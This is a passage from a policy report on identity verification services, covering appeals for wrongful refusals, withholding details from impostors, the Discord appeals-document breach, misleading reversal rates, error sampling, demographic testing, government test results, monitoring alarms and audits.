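| Interim access | The applicant loses income or a home while waiting | Successful appeals from people who no longer need the result |
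| A deadline | Difficult cases stay in the queue | The age of the oldest open cases |
| A reasoned answer | Staff send standard text | Identical wording in unrelated cases |
| Corrected records | The service changes one record and leaves the others | The same person failing again for the same reason |

Suppose the example service refuses the applicant who scored 57, after two reviewers doubted her selfies. The notice should tell her which step she failed, what might fix the problem, how to appeal and how long she has. A wrong reason can do more harm than a vague one, because it leads her to collect evidence on the wrong point. The service could find wrong reasons by checking a sample of notices against the case files. Such a check at Uber could have found that one man had received two different reasons in one evening.

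Someone who cannot verify her identity often has no account to log in to. NIST's rule about a public website lets her read the instructions, but she also needs a way to appeal by phone, by post or in person. The service can't reasonably require her to pass the failed check before hearing her appeal. It can accept an appeal from anyone who quotes the case number, and reveal nothing from the file until that person has supplied more evidence.

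A service must keep the selfie, the document images, the check results and the first reviewer's notes until the deadline for appeals has passed. Uber restored Manjang's account when the selfie was missing and it could not confirm the failure, but another organisation might have let the refusal stand. A service should decide in advance what it will do if it has lost the evidence, and the fairest rule is probably to cancel the refusal and offer a fresh check.

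Someone who did not make the first decision should review the appeal, but that alone is not enough. Manjang's complaint went to support staff who had no access to the face-check records, so they could not have reviewed the decision properly. Even a qualified reviewer who looks at the same poorly lit selfie may well repeat the mistake, since people tend to find the same faces difficult to match. The reviewer also knows that every applicant in the queue has already failed verification, so the test cases planted in it should include genuine applicants.

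New evidence, such as a second document or a session with a trusted referee, is the best protection against repeating the first error because it gives the reviewer information that the failed check could not. Another attempt at the same check does not count as new evidence. Biometric Update's *Social media giants not properly following Australia age check rules, says eSafety* reports that eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, criticised platforms that let children under 16 repeat one age check until they got a result of 16 or over. The criticism came in a review of the country's minimum age law for social media. If a check wrongly passes someone one time in ten, and each attempt is independent, five attempts give a 41% chance of getting through.

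Some people cannot wait for the result of an appeal. A service could give them temporary access, but whether this is worthwhile depends on how many of the people who appeal are genuine. If five in six are genuine, giving all of them access is worthwhile as long as each impostor does less than five times the harm that each genuine applicant avoids. But impostors may learn that an appeal brings access. If they came to outnumber genuine applicants by 20 to one, access would be worthwhile only if each impostor did less than a twentieth of the harm that each genuine applicant avoided. Temporary access should therefore be small in value and easy to reverse. For example, a benefit agency might make one part-payment.

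An existing user is a better candidate for provisional access during an appeal than a new applicant, because the service has some record of how the account has been used. By Uber's count, Manjang had passed 42 of 43 checks. Uber could have let him keep working with a live check at the start of each shift, which would also have addressed its suspicion that he was sharing the account.

NIST sets no deadline for appeals, so the relying service has to choose one within any legal limit. UK rules, for example, allow a month to act on a request for human intervention. Someone appealing about rent money needs an answer within days. The service should also specify what happens if it misses the deadline. It could pass the case to a manager who can grant temporary access.

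Temoshok and colleagues recommend tracking the average time taken to resolve redress requests. The service should also report its longest waits and the age of every open appeal, because an average can hide the worst delays and leaves out cases that are still open. If 95% of appeals took two days and 5% took as long as Manjang's, the average would be about nine days.

A reasoned answer names the evidence the reviewer considered and explains what she concluded from it. An agent told Manjang that Uber had reviewed his account, but his lawyers later quoted the company as "unable to establish what review (if any) took place". This is less likely to happen when reviewers have to write down what they examined. If the reviewer upholds the refusal, the answer should also tell the applicant what other ways to verify their identity remain.

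After a decision is reversed, the records based on it still need correcting. The provider may still have a failed check on file, the relying service may still list the application as refused, and a fraud team may still have a warning against the applicant's phone. If the provider reported the failure to other relying services, they need the correction too. Under Uber's rules at the time, a second failed check at any later date led to suspension, subject to appeal, so a courier with one uncorrected mistake on his record faced suspension if he failed again. The applicant also needs to be told the result, and may be owed payments that she missed. NIST describes redress as a remedy after harm, and reopening an account does not remedy 139 days without work.

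### Explaining a refusal without helping impostors

Any useful reason given for a failed verification may also reach an impostor. The guidelines already forbid providers to let a failed applicant work out which of her details match official records, and a calculation shows why. Suppose an impostor has narrowed his victim's date of birth to ten possibilities and her address to three, and the service allows three attempts. If it tells him only that something did not match, he can test three of the 30 combinations, which gives him a 10% chance. If it tells him which detail was wrong, he can keep the correct one and change the other. By the third attempt he is certain of the address and has tried three of the ten dates, so his chance is 30%.

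This reasoning does not apply to every kind of refusal. The table shows one way to separate what the service reveals from what it withholds. The entry on mismatched details follows NIST's rule, and the other entries are matters of judgement.

| Reason for refusal | What the service can tell the applicant | What it should withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Poor photograph | The fault, such as glare, and how to avoid it | Nothing |
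| Document it does not accept | The rule, and a list of accepted documents | Nothing |
| Face comparison | The selfie did not look enough like the portrait, which is eight years old | The score and the threshold |
| Details that do not match records | Some details did not match, and these documents may help | Which detail was wrong |
| Sign of fraud | A security check failed, and a person can look at the case | The sign itself, at first |

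An impostor gains very little from learning that his photograph was blurred, since anyone can see the blur. An exact similarity score is more useful to him because he could adjust a forged image and check whether the score rises. The person who decides the appeal should still see the score.

It also becomes safe to reveal more during an appeal as the applicant proves more about her identity. Once a woman has shown a referee her passport and marriage certificate, the referee can tell her that an official record still has her maiden name, which she needs to know to correct it. A reviewer can also investigate a warning without revealing the rule behind it. If one device submitted forty applications, the reviewer can ask an applicant where she applied. If she names a library where the other thirty-nine were also submitted, the warning has an innocent explanation.

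Security concerns can justify giving a user a short explanation, but never a false one. If Uber had told Manjang that it was concerned about log-ins on 28 and 29 April, he could have explained where he was. Someone who really was sharing an account would have learned only that Uber notices log-ins from different places, which they could probably have guessed.

An impostor may also use an appeal to gain access. Temoshok and colleagues require organisations to assess how well their redress process resists fraud, and to add controls to prevent, detect and remedy it. One sensible control is to send the outcome to an address or phone number that the service validated earlier, even if the person appealing has supplied a new one. Otherwise an impostor could appeal in a victim's name and receive the result. A genuine applicant who has moved would then need another way to prove the change of address,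 which is a reason to let a trusted referee handle the case.

### Identity documents in the appeals queue

People who appeal often send the service more sensitive documents than people who pass. This can happen even with age checks, which need not establish who someone is. Discord, a messaging platform, asked some users who challenged the result of an age check for a photograph of a government ID. *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (Discord, 2025) reports that someone compromised 5CA, a customer service contractor, and tried to extort money from Discord. The company estimated that the attack might have exposed the ID photographs of about 70,000 users, which the contractor had used to review age-related appeals. The intruder also gained access to users' names, contact details and messages with support agents.

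The size of the breach and the blame for it are still disputed. SecurityWeek reports that the hackers claimed to have over 2 million ID photographs. A Discord spokesperson told The Record that such numbers were wrong and part of an extortion attempt, and that the company had stopped working with the contractor. According to Proton, which sells privacy software, 5CA denied both that it handled government IDs for Discord and that anyone had hacked its systems, but acknowledged that human error might have played a part.

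The breach does not seem to have affected the main age check. The body that certifies k-ID, a company that coordinates age checks for Discord, stated in *Discord Security Incident* (Allen, 2025) that the incident did not involve k-ID and that k-ID never stores ID documents. A provider can therefore design its standard process carefully and still accumulate passports in its support system, because people who fail the check have to send them in to appeal. Fortune (2026) recalled the breach when another of Discord's contractors came under scrutiny over users' information. According to a reposted article, *Fury over Discord's age checks explodes after shady Persona test in UK*, Discord still planned to ask for IDs in appeals and told critics that it promptly deleted most of this data.

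Deleting evidence on a date linked to the appeal can reduce both the risk that reviewers lack a photograph they need, as happened at Uber, and the risk that a service holds far too many, as Discord's contractor apparently did. If the example service kept the files of all 198,990 applicants it refuses each year for 60 days, it would hold about 33,000 people's files at any time, compared with nearly 600,000 if it kept them for three years. When someone appeals, the service should keep their file until the case closes, then delete the images and keep a written record of what they showed and the reasons for the decision.

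Documents sent in an appeal should go straight to the system that holds the original evidence, where reviewers can examine images without downloading them. They should not go into a support ticket that any agent can open. An applicant who does not want to upload her passport again should be able to show it in person, if the service offers that.

### Why the reversal rate misleads

A service can easily work out its reversal rate, the share of appeals in which it changes the decision. This rate depends as much on who appeals as on how often the service is wrong, so it is not a reliable measure of error on its own.

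Suppose the example service has no earlier human review, so it refuses 99,000 genuine applicants and 99,990 impostors. If 5% of the genuine applicants and 1% of the impostors appeal, the service receives 4,950 justified appeals and about 1,000 unjustified ones. A perfect reviewer would reverse 4,950 of these 5,950 refusals, or about 83%, even though only about 50% of all refusals were wrong.

With a perfect reviewer, the relationship is:

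- Successful appeals per failed appeal = (wrong refusals ÷ correct refusals) × (appeal rate of genuine applicants ÷ appeal rate of impostors)

Here that is 0.99 × 5, or 4.95 successful appeals for each failure. The software makes the same mistakes in every row of the next table.

| Genuine applicants who appeal | Impostors who appeal | Reviewer | Reversal rate | Genuine applicants restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
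| 5% | 1% | Perfect | 83% | 4,950 |
| 5% | 5% | Perfect | 50% | 4,950 |
| 1% | 5% | Perfect | 17% | 990 |
| 20% | 1% | Perfect | 95% | 19,800 |
| 5% | 1% | Rejects every impostor and half of the genuine applicants | 42% | 2,475 |
| 5% | 1% | Accepts everyone | 100% | 4,950, along with about 1,000 impostors |

A provider that has discouraged most genuine applicants from appealing might cite its 17% reversal rate to claim that its refusals are nearly always right. The service with the 95% rate corrects four times as many mistakes as the one in the first row, yet a critic might take its rate as evidence of terrible software. The rate also understates real improvement. If the provider halved its wrong refusals and the same shares of people appealed, the reversal rate would fall only from 83% to 71%.

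The reversal rate also cannot show how accurate the reviewers are. If they misjudged 10% of genuine applicants and 10% of impostors, they would reverse 77% of appeals, close to the 83% that perfect reviewers would reverse. But they would also accept about 100 impostors, ten times as many as the face comparison had accepted.

Temoshok and colleagues recommend counting redress requests and measuring how long they take, but their list of measures does not include how many succeed. An organisation that publishes appeal figures should give the number of refusals, appeals and reversals for each step at which people failed. Discord's figure of 70,000 counts users whose documents the breach may have exposed. It does not show how many people appealed, how many won or how long they waited.

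### Whether appeals can replace earlier checks

A provider might propose to let the software decide alone and rely on appeals to correct its mistakes. Even at half an hour each, the 5,950 appeals would need only two reviewers, working about 2,975 hours a year in total. They would see mostly genuine applicants, many with new evidence, and the service would spend nothing on people who had no complaint.

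But under these assumptions, 94,050 of the 99,000 wrongly refused applicants would get no remedy. Reviewing applications that score between 55 and 60 with three reviewers would correct 44,550 wrongful refusals, even if the reviewers made mistakes. That is nine times as many as a perfect appeals process would correct. Appeals could match this only if 45% of wrongly refused applicants appealed.

The 5% is an assumption, and a well-designed process could raise it. A person's failure to appeal is poor evidence that a refusal was right or did no harm, as is the silence of the Florida and Georgia claimants who never tried ID.me. Defenders of appeals could argue that people who don't appeal had less to lose, and some will have opened an account elsewhere, but others may not have understood the notice or been able to spend another day on the phone.

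Appeals also miss almost all cases in which the service wrongly accepts an impostor. The impostor has no reason to complain. The victim may complain if the notice reaches her and she understands it, but she is reporting fraud on an account she never opened, so she has no refusal to appeal. The service needs a way for her to report the fraud too.

Combining the two kinds of review would help more people than either alone. If reviewers first restored 44,550 applicants from the band and 5% of the remaining 54,450 then won an appeal, about 47,270 people would get a remedy, but more than half of those whom the software wrongly refused would not.

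## Measuring the whole system and acting on the results

Case review and appeals would miss some applicants. The example service can help them only by making fewer mistakes, so someone has to measure how often the whole process fails, find out why, and change the process.

Temoshok and colleagues require organisations to run a documented programme for measuring the whole system and acting on the results, drawing on performance figures, complaints, fraud investigations and reports of new threats. NIST's *Change Log* lists the performance figures among the additions in the 2025 revision. NIST recommends its list of figures but does not require it, so a relying service that wants them should name them in its contract with the provider. ATARC's *Implementation Guide* (2026), in which a working group of government and industry specialists explains how to adopt the revision, presents continuous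 evaluation as the last of five steps in managing identity risk.

### What the recommended figures leave out

| Figure | What it counts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, overall and by route | People who complete verification | Impostors who pass also raise it |
| Failure rate, overall and by route | People who start but cannot complete every step | Correct refusals raise it as much as wrong ones |
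| Adjusted failure rate | Failures after allowing for suspected fraud | Genuine applicants whom the service wrongly suspects |
| Abandonment rate | People who stop without failing a step | Their reasons for stopping |
| Failure rate by step | People who fail at each step | People who never reached that step |
| Confirmed, suspected and reported fraud | The share of all verifications and logins that were fraudulent | Fraud that nobody noticed |
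| Redress requests and average resolution time | Complaints and how long they take | People who never complained, and the longest waits |

NIST calculates the pass rate over all applicants, including impostors. The example service passes 98.01% of applicants, and a perfect service would pass 99%, because 1% are impostors. A service could meet a target of 99.5% only by passing some impostors.

The adjusted failure rate is meant to correct for this, but NIST does not specify how to calculate it. If the example service excluded from its failures exactly the 99,990 impostors it refused, 99,000 failures would remain. If it also wrongly suspected 30,000 of the genuine applicants it refused, only 69,000 would remain, so suspecting more applicants would make the service appear to perform better. It should also publish the unadjusted rate and explain what counts as suspicion.

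A service can lower its failure rate without getting more people through. If its app asks people for another photograph instead of telling them they have failed, some will close the app, and the service will record that they gave up. The failure and abandonment rates therefore make sense only together. The service should also record how many attempts people needed. NIST's figures are counts of people, so someone who passes on the sixth attempt looks the same as someone who passes on the first.

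The failure rate at each step depends on who reaches it. A document check that rejects blurred photographs stops many people with poor cameras before they take a selfie. If the provider fixes that check, those people go on to the face comparison, and its failure rate may rise even though the comparison itself has not changed.

Most of the fraud figures combine verifications with logins, which can hide a rise in verification fraud. Suppose the example service finds 20,000 fraudulent logins a year and 110 impostors who passed verification. If the number of impostors doubled, total fraud would rise by only about half a percent. NIST also recommends counting fraud separately for each verification route, and anyone overseeing verification should watch that count instead.

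No single organisation holds all of this information. The provider sees the failures, while the relying service often learns about fraud first, when a payment goes to the wrong person. Temoshok and colleagues note that payment fraud data can reveal weaknesses in identity checks. They require an organisation's own fraud and security teams to exchange information, and recommend that relying services and providers make similar arrangements in their contracts.

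### Estimating wrong refusals from a sample

None of these figures shows how many decisions were wrong, because the service does not know which of the people it refused were genuine. It can estimate how many refusals were wrong by investigating a random sample of them far more thoroughly than the original check did. An investigator might write to the person at an address from official records, rather than the one on the application, and ask them to come in with more documents.

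If a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen refusals turn out to be wrong, the 95% margin of error is about:

- 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

At the example service, just under half of all refusals are wrong. Reviewing a sample of 1,000 refusals would estimate that share to within about three percentage points, or roughly 93,000 to 105,000 wrong refusals a year. At an hour per case, one person would need about eight months. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 9,600 cases.

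A much smaller service would need almost as large a sample, because precision depends mainly on the number of cases sampled and very little on the share of refusals they represent. Results for subgroups are less precise. If the 1,000 cases came equally from ten phone models, the margin of error for each model would be about ten percentage points.

Missing replies can cause a larger error than chance does. Suppose investigators settle 700 of the 1,000 cases and find 400 genuine applicants and 300 impostors. If the other 300 were all impostors, 40% of the refusals were wrong. If they were all genuine, the figure is 70%. Impostors have good reason to ignore the letter, but genuine applicants may also fail to reply because they have moved or lost patience with the agency. The service should trace a small sample thoroughly before it considers drawing a larger one.

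Investigators also make mistakes, and the service can correct for these if it has measured them with test cases. As in the routing calculation, *a* is the share of impostors whom investigators wrongly accept and *r* the share of genuine people whom they wrongly reject. If they judge a share *q* of the sample to be genuine, the true share is about:

- (*q* − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *r*)

If both error rates are 10% and investigators judge 26% of refused applicants to be genuine, the corrected figure is 20%. The two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out when the true share is close to one half, so the example service's figure would need little correction.

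### Estimating wrong acceptances

Random sampling works as poorly for counting wrong acceptances as it does for catching individual impostors. Only about one in 980,000 acceptances at the example service is wrong, so investigators would have to examine about 2.5 million for a 95% chance of finding at least one. A small sample can still reveal a common fault, such as a document check that did not run, but the service needs other ways to count impostors.

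**Test attacks.** The service can pay specialists to attack it with forged licences, masks and injected video. If 12 of 300 forged licences got through, the estimated miss rate would be 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 7%. This estimate applies only to forgeries like those tested, and it doesn't measure how many impostors use them. Under the NIST standard, providers must test their image analysis against available forgeries and, on request, tell relying services which kinds they used and what share the software missed. A relying service should ask for this information, because a provider that tested only crude forgeries can report a very low miss rate.

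To measure the false match rate, a tester runs the software on pairs of photographs known to show different people and counts how many pairs it accepts. If the true rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent comparisons is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives *n* ≈ 3 / *f*. To support a claim that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 30,000 comparisons without an error. If one error occurs, the tester needs about 47,000.

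A product that barely meets the limit has a 5% chance of passing the error-free test, while one with an error rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 74% chance. Less strict tests need fewer comparisons. The FIDO Alliance, which certifies biometric products for consumer devices, judges them by the upper end of an 80% confidence range, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on age estimation software. At that confidence level, about 16,000 error-free comparisons are enough.

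The comparisons must also be independent. A tester can form 31,125 pairs from only 250 people, but each person then appears in 249 of them. One man with a very ordinary face could cause many of the errors, and another group of 250 might include nobody like him. Forming that many independent pairs would require about 60,000 people. A tester with fewer volunteers can reuse them, but should calculate the uncertainty from the number of people as well as the number of pairs.

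The false match rate also depends on which pairs of people are compared. NIST slides on measuring face recognition recommend comparing people of similar age, sex and ethnicity. Comparing random strangers gives a lower rate, so a relying service should ask for both figures.

**Fraud follow-up.** Victims, banks and investigators find some wrong acceptances later. NIST requires the notice sent after a successful verification to explain how the recipient can dispute it, so disputes are one source of reports. Many victims will never see or understand the notice, but comparing two separate sources shows roughly how many cases both missed. Suppose victims report 40 impostors, payment investigators find 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The investigators found 12 of the 40 cases that victims reported, or 30%. If they also found 30% of all cases, the total is about 100, of which the two lists contain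 only 58.

This method assumes that cases on one list are no more likely than other cases to appear on the second. If both sources mostly find the most obvious frauds, the lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. Reports also arrive months late, so a recent fall in confirmed fraud may mean only that victims have not noticed the fraud yet.

### Whether some groups fare worse

Software that performs acceptably on average can still often fail a particular group of people. Under NIST's rule, biometric verification may perform no more than 25% worse for any demographic group than for the whole population. In an example from Temoshok and colleagues, an overall false non-match rate of 0.006 allows a group's rate to reach 0.0075. The same rule applies to the false match rate. Providers must consider sex, age and skin tone where these affect performance.

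Checking compliance takes far more data than most tests collect. Suppose the overall false non-match rate is 1% and the tester wants to know whether a group's rate has reached 1.25%. The number of genuine attempts needed from that group is:

- *n* = [*z*₁√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *z*₂√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

Here *p*₀ is 0.01 and *p*₁ is 0.0125. Setting *z*₁ to 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and setting *z*₂ to 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a group with a rate of 1.25%. The required sample is about 10,600 attempts.

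| Overall rate | Highest rate allowed for a group | Attempts or comparisons needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10.5% of genuine people refused | 13.1% | About 900 |
| 1% false non-match rate | 1.25% | About 10,600 |
| 0.1% false non-match rate | 0.125% | About 107,000 |
| 0.01% false match rate | 0.0125% | About 1.07 million |

The first row applies the same ratio to a complete process, although the rule does not cover complete processes. As software improves, it becomes harder to show that it treats groups alike. If a provider tests 500 people per group and finds no significant difference, that is very weak evidence of equal treatment.

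Checking more groups makes a false alarm more likely. If a tester checks ten groups that the software treats equally, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is about a 40% chance that at least one group will appear to do worse. The tester should require stronger evidence of a difference for each group or repeat the test on any group that appears to do worse.

The rule has two weaknesses. First, it compares each group with an average that includes that group. If half of all applicants have a false non-match rate of 0.75% and the other half have 1.25%, the overall rate is 1% and the service complies, although it rejects the second half 67% more often than the first. Second, the rule limits only the ratio of a group's rate to the overall rate. A product with an overall rate of 0.5% and a rate of 0.7% for one group breaks the rule, while a product with rates of 1% and 1.25% complies,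 even though both of its rates are higher. A relying service should therefore compare the actual rates for each group as well as the ratio.

Most services do not know their applicants' skin tone or ethnicity, and many applicants would reasonably object to disclosing either. Temoshok and colleagues recommend that services avoid collecting extra personal information where possible, and look for differences using data they already have, such as age, sex, region and zip code.

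Location is a weak substitute for ethnicity. Suppose a service wrongly refuses 1.5% of one ethnic group and 1% of everyone else. If the group makes up 60% of the population in some areas and 10% in others, the wrongful refusal rates in those areas are 1.3% and 1.05%, so comparing areas shows only half of the real difference. Slow internet connections or older phones could produce the same gap. A difference between areas is a reason to investigate, but similar rates do not prove that the service treats ethnic groups equally.

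Live data also mix genuine applicants with impostors. At the example service, impostors account for half of all refusals. In a region where 1.5% of applicants were impostors instead of 1%, the refusal rate would be about 2.5% instead of 2%. The region would appear to do 25% worse, even though the software refused genuine applicants at the same rate. A service should investigate a sample of refusals in that region and elsewhere before it attributes the difference to the software or to fraud.

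The alternative is to recruit volunteers to describe themselves for a test. NIST requires participation to be voluntary when a provider tests with real users. Using volunteers protects everyone else's privacy and avoids the problem of impostors, but volunteers may be more comfortable with technology than people who struggle with the service.

### What independent tests found

The US government has run several tests of this kind, with very different designs.

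| Test | What it covered | Scale | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Services Administration (GSA) study | Five complete products | 3,991 people using their own phones | Products refused 10.5% to 53.1% of genuine people |
| First Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests, documents | 12 document checks | 1,000 genuine and 1,000 fake cards | Results varied with the phone and the state that issued the card |
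| First DHS tests, faces | 16 face-matching systems | 1,633 volunteers and over 500,000 comparisons of different people | Nine systems had false non-match rates below 1% |
| First DHS tests, attacks | 21 attack-detection systems | 660 people and over 1,200 attacks | Four systems stopped every attack |
| DHS tests in 2025 | 7 document checks, 16 face-matching systems and 18 attack-detection systems | 1,632 volunteers in the face test | Ten face-matching systems met every minimum target, but only one document check met the targets for both kinds of error |
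| NIST face recognition evaluation | Face-matching algorithms only | Stored border, visa and police photographs | NIST reports error rates for each algorithm and updates them continually |

In the GSA study, Fatima and colleagues had each participant try all five products in random order, and participants did not learn whether they had passed. The researchers also submitted known fraudulent applications at random to check that vendors had not tuned their products to accept everybody. To judge whether a product treated groups differently, they resampled their data 1,000 times and calculated how far a group's refusal rate could plausibly differ from the average by chance, allowing for the number of groups compared.

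Two products treated all groups alike by this standard. One refused 15.8% of people overall, but a significantly higher share of black participants and a higher share of people with the darkest skin tones. Another refused 14.6% overall, but a significantly lower share of Asian American and Pacific Islander participants. The researchers judged the fifth product, the worst overall, to be unreliable in general.

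This study's standard for "equitable" is weaker than NIST's 25% rule. The best product refused 10.5% of people, with a margin of 4.5 points either way, so a group with a refusal rate of 15%, which is 43% worse than average, would still have counted as equitable. The margin was wide because some groups were small, and only 576 participants had the darkest skin tones. The study provides good evidence of large differences in some products, but it cannot rule out moderate differences in the others.

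Three of the five products used face-matching algorithms that NIST had evaluated. Since only one product refused fewer than 14% of people, at least two of those three refused 14% or more. NIST's evaluation of an algorithm therefore does not guarantee that most applicants will get through the complete process.

GSA did not publish which results belonged to which product. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024) describes the results as preliminary and reports that GSA planned a final version with an analysis of every step. GSA also said the final version would explore the causes of failures, which providers need to know to fix them.

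Testing each step separately, as the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) did, makes the causes of errors easier to find. In the first round, 55% of face-matching errors occurred when the software tried to extract the portrait from the document, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. Better face-matching software would not have prevented those errors. Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance* identifies rotated portraits as a common difficulty.

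In the same tests, active attack detection wrongly rejected 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 and over. The median passive system made no errors with genuine users. A service with many older applicants might do better with a passive system, but only if that system also stops enough attacks.

Setting a threshold that would produce a chosen false match rate was also difficult for most systems in the first round. A provider therefore needs to measure the rate on photographs like those its applicants send, whatever threshold the vendor recommends.

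For the NIST evaluation, vendors submit algorithms, which NIST runs on large collections of existing photographs. It reports both kinds of error with confidence intervals, and breaks results down by age, gender and country of origin. Fatima and colleagues point out that it does not test the app, the document check or attack detection. Of these tests, it is the least able to predict how many applicants a service will refuse. It is the best for comparing algorithms, because they are all tested on the same photographs. A buyer should look for results for the exact version that the provider uses, since those for an earlier version may no longer apply.

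### Why test results may not hold in use

Small failure rates at each step add up. If a document check rejects 10% of genuine documents, attack detection rejects 5% of genuine people and the face comparison rejects 1%, about 15% of genuine applicants fail somewhere, assuming the failures are independent. Three of the five products in the GSA study refused between 14% and 16%. A provider that publishes results for each step should also publish the result for the complete process.

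Test conditions also differ from those at home. The 2025 face-matching test used three smartphones, according to Biometric Update, while the public uses hundreds of models. The document test used genuine cards from only two states, Maryland and California. Volunteers at a test centre have staff nearby and no benefit at stake, whereas an applicant at home may be making a fourth attempt in poor light. NIST requires providers to assess their biometric software in conditions substantially similar to those of actual use, including the devices people are expected to have. Few outside tests meet that standard for any particular service.

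Another limitation is that DHS did not name the products it tested, and the vendors that have identified themselves are mostly those with good results to advertise. A relying service should ask its provider whether its product was tested and which results were for that product.

A test also covers only one version of the software at one time. Performance changes afterwards as the provider updates the app, states redesign their licences, new phones process images differently and impostors learn new methods. Temoshok and colleagues require organisations that use AI in identity checks to tell those who rely on them how often the models change and to share the results of all tests. They recommend that providers run internal tests whenever a vendor updates its biometric algorithm. Between tests, the service has to use its daily figures to find problems.

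### Deciding in advance when to act

Busy staff can usually think of an innocent explanation for an unusual figure. A service can keep them from dismissing a real problem by setting alarm levels in advance and specifying what happens when a figure reaches them.

The example service receives about 27,400 applications a day and refuses about 545. If daily refusals varied only by chance, their standard deviation would be about 23, and an alarm set three standard deviations above the average would sound at 614 refusals. Real figures vary more, because the number of applications differs on weekdays and after mass redundancies, so the service should set the alarm level from its own history and compare refusal rates instead of counts.

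It also needs separate alarms for each phone model, app version, region, document type and step. With 50 alarms set at three standard deviations, chance alone would trigger one about every two weeks, which a small team can investigate. At two standard deviations, there would be more than one false alarm a day, and staff would soon ignore them.

The levels in the next table are suggestions based on judgement, not requirements of any standard.

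| Signal | Alarm level | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals or abandonments on one phone model or app version | Three standard deviations above normal | Pause the latest update and compare versions the same day |
| A group's false non-match rate | More than 25% above the overall rate in a large enough test | Offer that group another route at once, and set a date for a repair |
| Test attacks | A method that the service used to stop now succeeds | Refer applications with signs of that method to a person |
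| Confirmed fraud | Several cases in a week that used the same method | Stop automatic acceptance on the affected route |
| Open appeals | Any case past its deadline | Pass the case to a manager who can decide it |

The continued monitoring that Green's institutional oversight requires is of little use unless someone can act on the results. One named person should therefore have the authority to change or stop the system, with a deputy for nights and holidays. That person should be able to act without first persuading the people whose revenue depends on the service. If the provider runs the software, the relying service's contract must extend this authority to the provider's system.

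A service can usually suspend part of the system and leave the rest running. If it is wrongly refusing people, it can suspend automatic refusals and continue to accept applicants automatically. If impostors are getting through, it can do the reverse. Lowering the threshold for people with a certain phone is a poor remedy for wrong refusals, because impostors could use that phone too.

The fallback also needs enough staff. If the example service closed its automated route and gave everyone a 15-minute video call, it would need about 6,850 hours of referees' time a day, or more than 1,000 referees. No service keeps that many in reserve, so a realistic fallback is the previous version of the software, with referees for the people it cannot verify.

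### An update that fails on older phones

Suppose 10% of the example service's applicants use older phones, and an app update compresses selfies from those phones too heavily. The share of genuine applicants using those phones who fail rises from 1% to 2%.

| | Refusals on a normal day | Refusals after the update | Alarm level |
|---|---|---|---|
| All phones | 545 | 572 | 614 |
| Older phones | 55 | 82 | 76 |

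The overall figure rises by only 5%, which is well within normal variation. If the service monitored only this figure, it might miss the problem for months, while making about 27 extra wrong refusals a day, or nearly 9,900 a year. The alarm for older phones has roughly a 70% chance of sounding on the first day and more than a 90% chance by the second.

An engineer then compares refusals on older phones that have the update with those on similar phones that do not. The difference suggests that the update is the cause, so the named person orders the provider to reverse it. She can do this before anyone finds the exact fault. Providers cannot easily recall an app once people have installed it, so they should build in a way to switch off new features remotely.

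Until the repair takes effect, the service suspends automatic refusals on older phones. It offers those applicants a video call with a referee or, where the assurance level permits, a code by post. If all 82 people a day chose a 15-minute call, the calls would take about 20 hours a day and need three to four referees.

Suppose the repair comes five days after the update. By then the service has refused about 410 people on older phones. Roughly a third of them failed because of the update, a third are genuine applicants who would have failed anyway, and a third are impostors. The records do not show who belongs to which group, so the service should reopen all 410 cases but not accept anyone automatically.

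How it reviews them depends on the fault. Here the compression damaged the selfies, so the applicants need to take new ones. If the update had changed only the comparison software, the provider could have run the stored selfies through the previous version. The service should write to the applicants, explain that the fault was its own, and treat a successful application as though it had arrived on the original date. It should also contact people on older phones who gave up during those five days, because they do not appear in the list of refusals.

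The provider should then test the faulty version with pairs of different people and with test attacks, in case it also let impostors in. The provider should add older phones to its tests before the next update, and release that update to a few users first. If only 5% of people with older phones had received the faulty update, the alarm would have taken about two weeks to detect it, but only about 18 more people would have failed in that time.

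### Outside audit

A provider that measures its own performance can choose photographs, a time period or a definition of suspected fraud that makes its results look better. NIST requires some independent tests but only recommends them for document checks, so a relying service should require them in its contract. NIST also lets providers publish only summaries of biometric results if they cover NIST's performance limits and the demographic groups tested, so the contract should give the auditor access to the full data.

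An auditor should test the version of the system that the public uses, at the threshold the service has set, from the first photograph to the final decision. She should also investigate a random sample of refusals that she has drawn herself, because the provider may leave out the cases it finds hardest to explain. The relying service or a regulator should choose and pay her, since an auditor who depends on the provider for her next contract has a reason to be lenient.

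The auditor should examine the alarm records as closely as the error rates. For each alarm, she can check when it sounded, who looked at it, what that person decided and whether the service went back to the people it had already refused. If dozens of alarms have sounded and nobody has paused an update or reopened a case, she should find out whether the alarms were all false or the named person had no real power to act. If no alarm has sounded for a year, she can ask the provider to introduce a harmless fault into a test copy of the system and see whether anyone notices.
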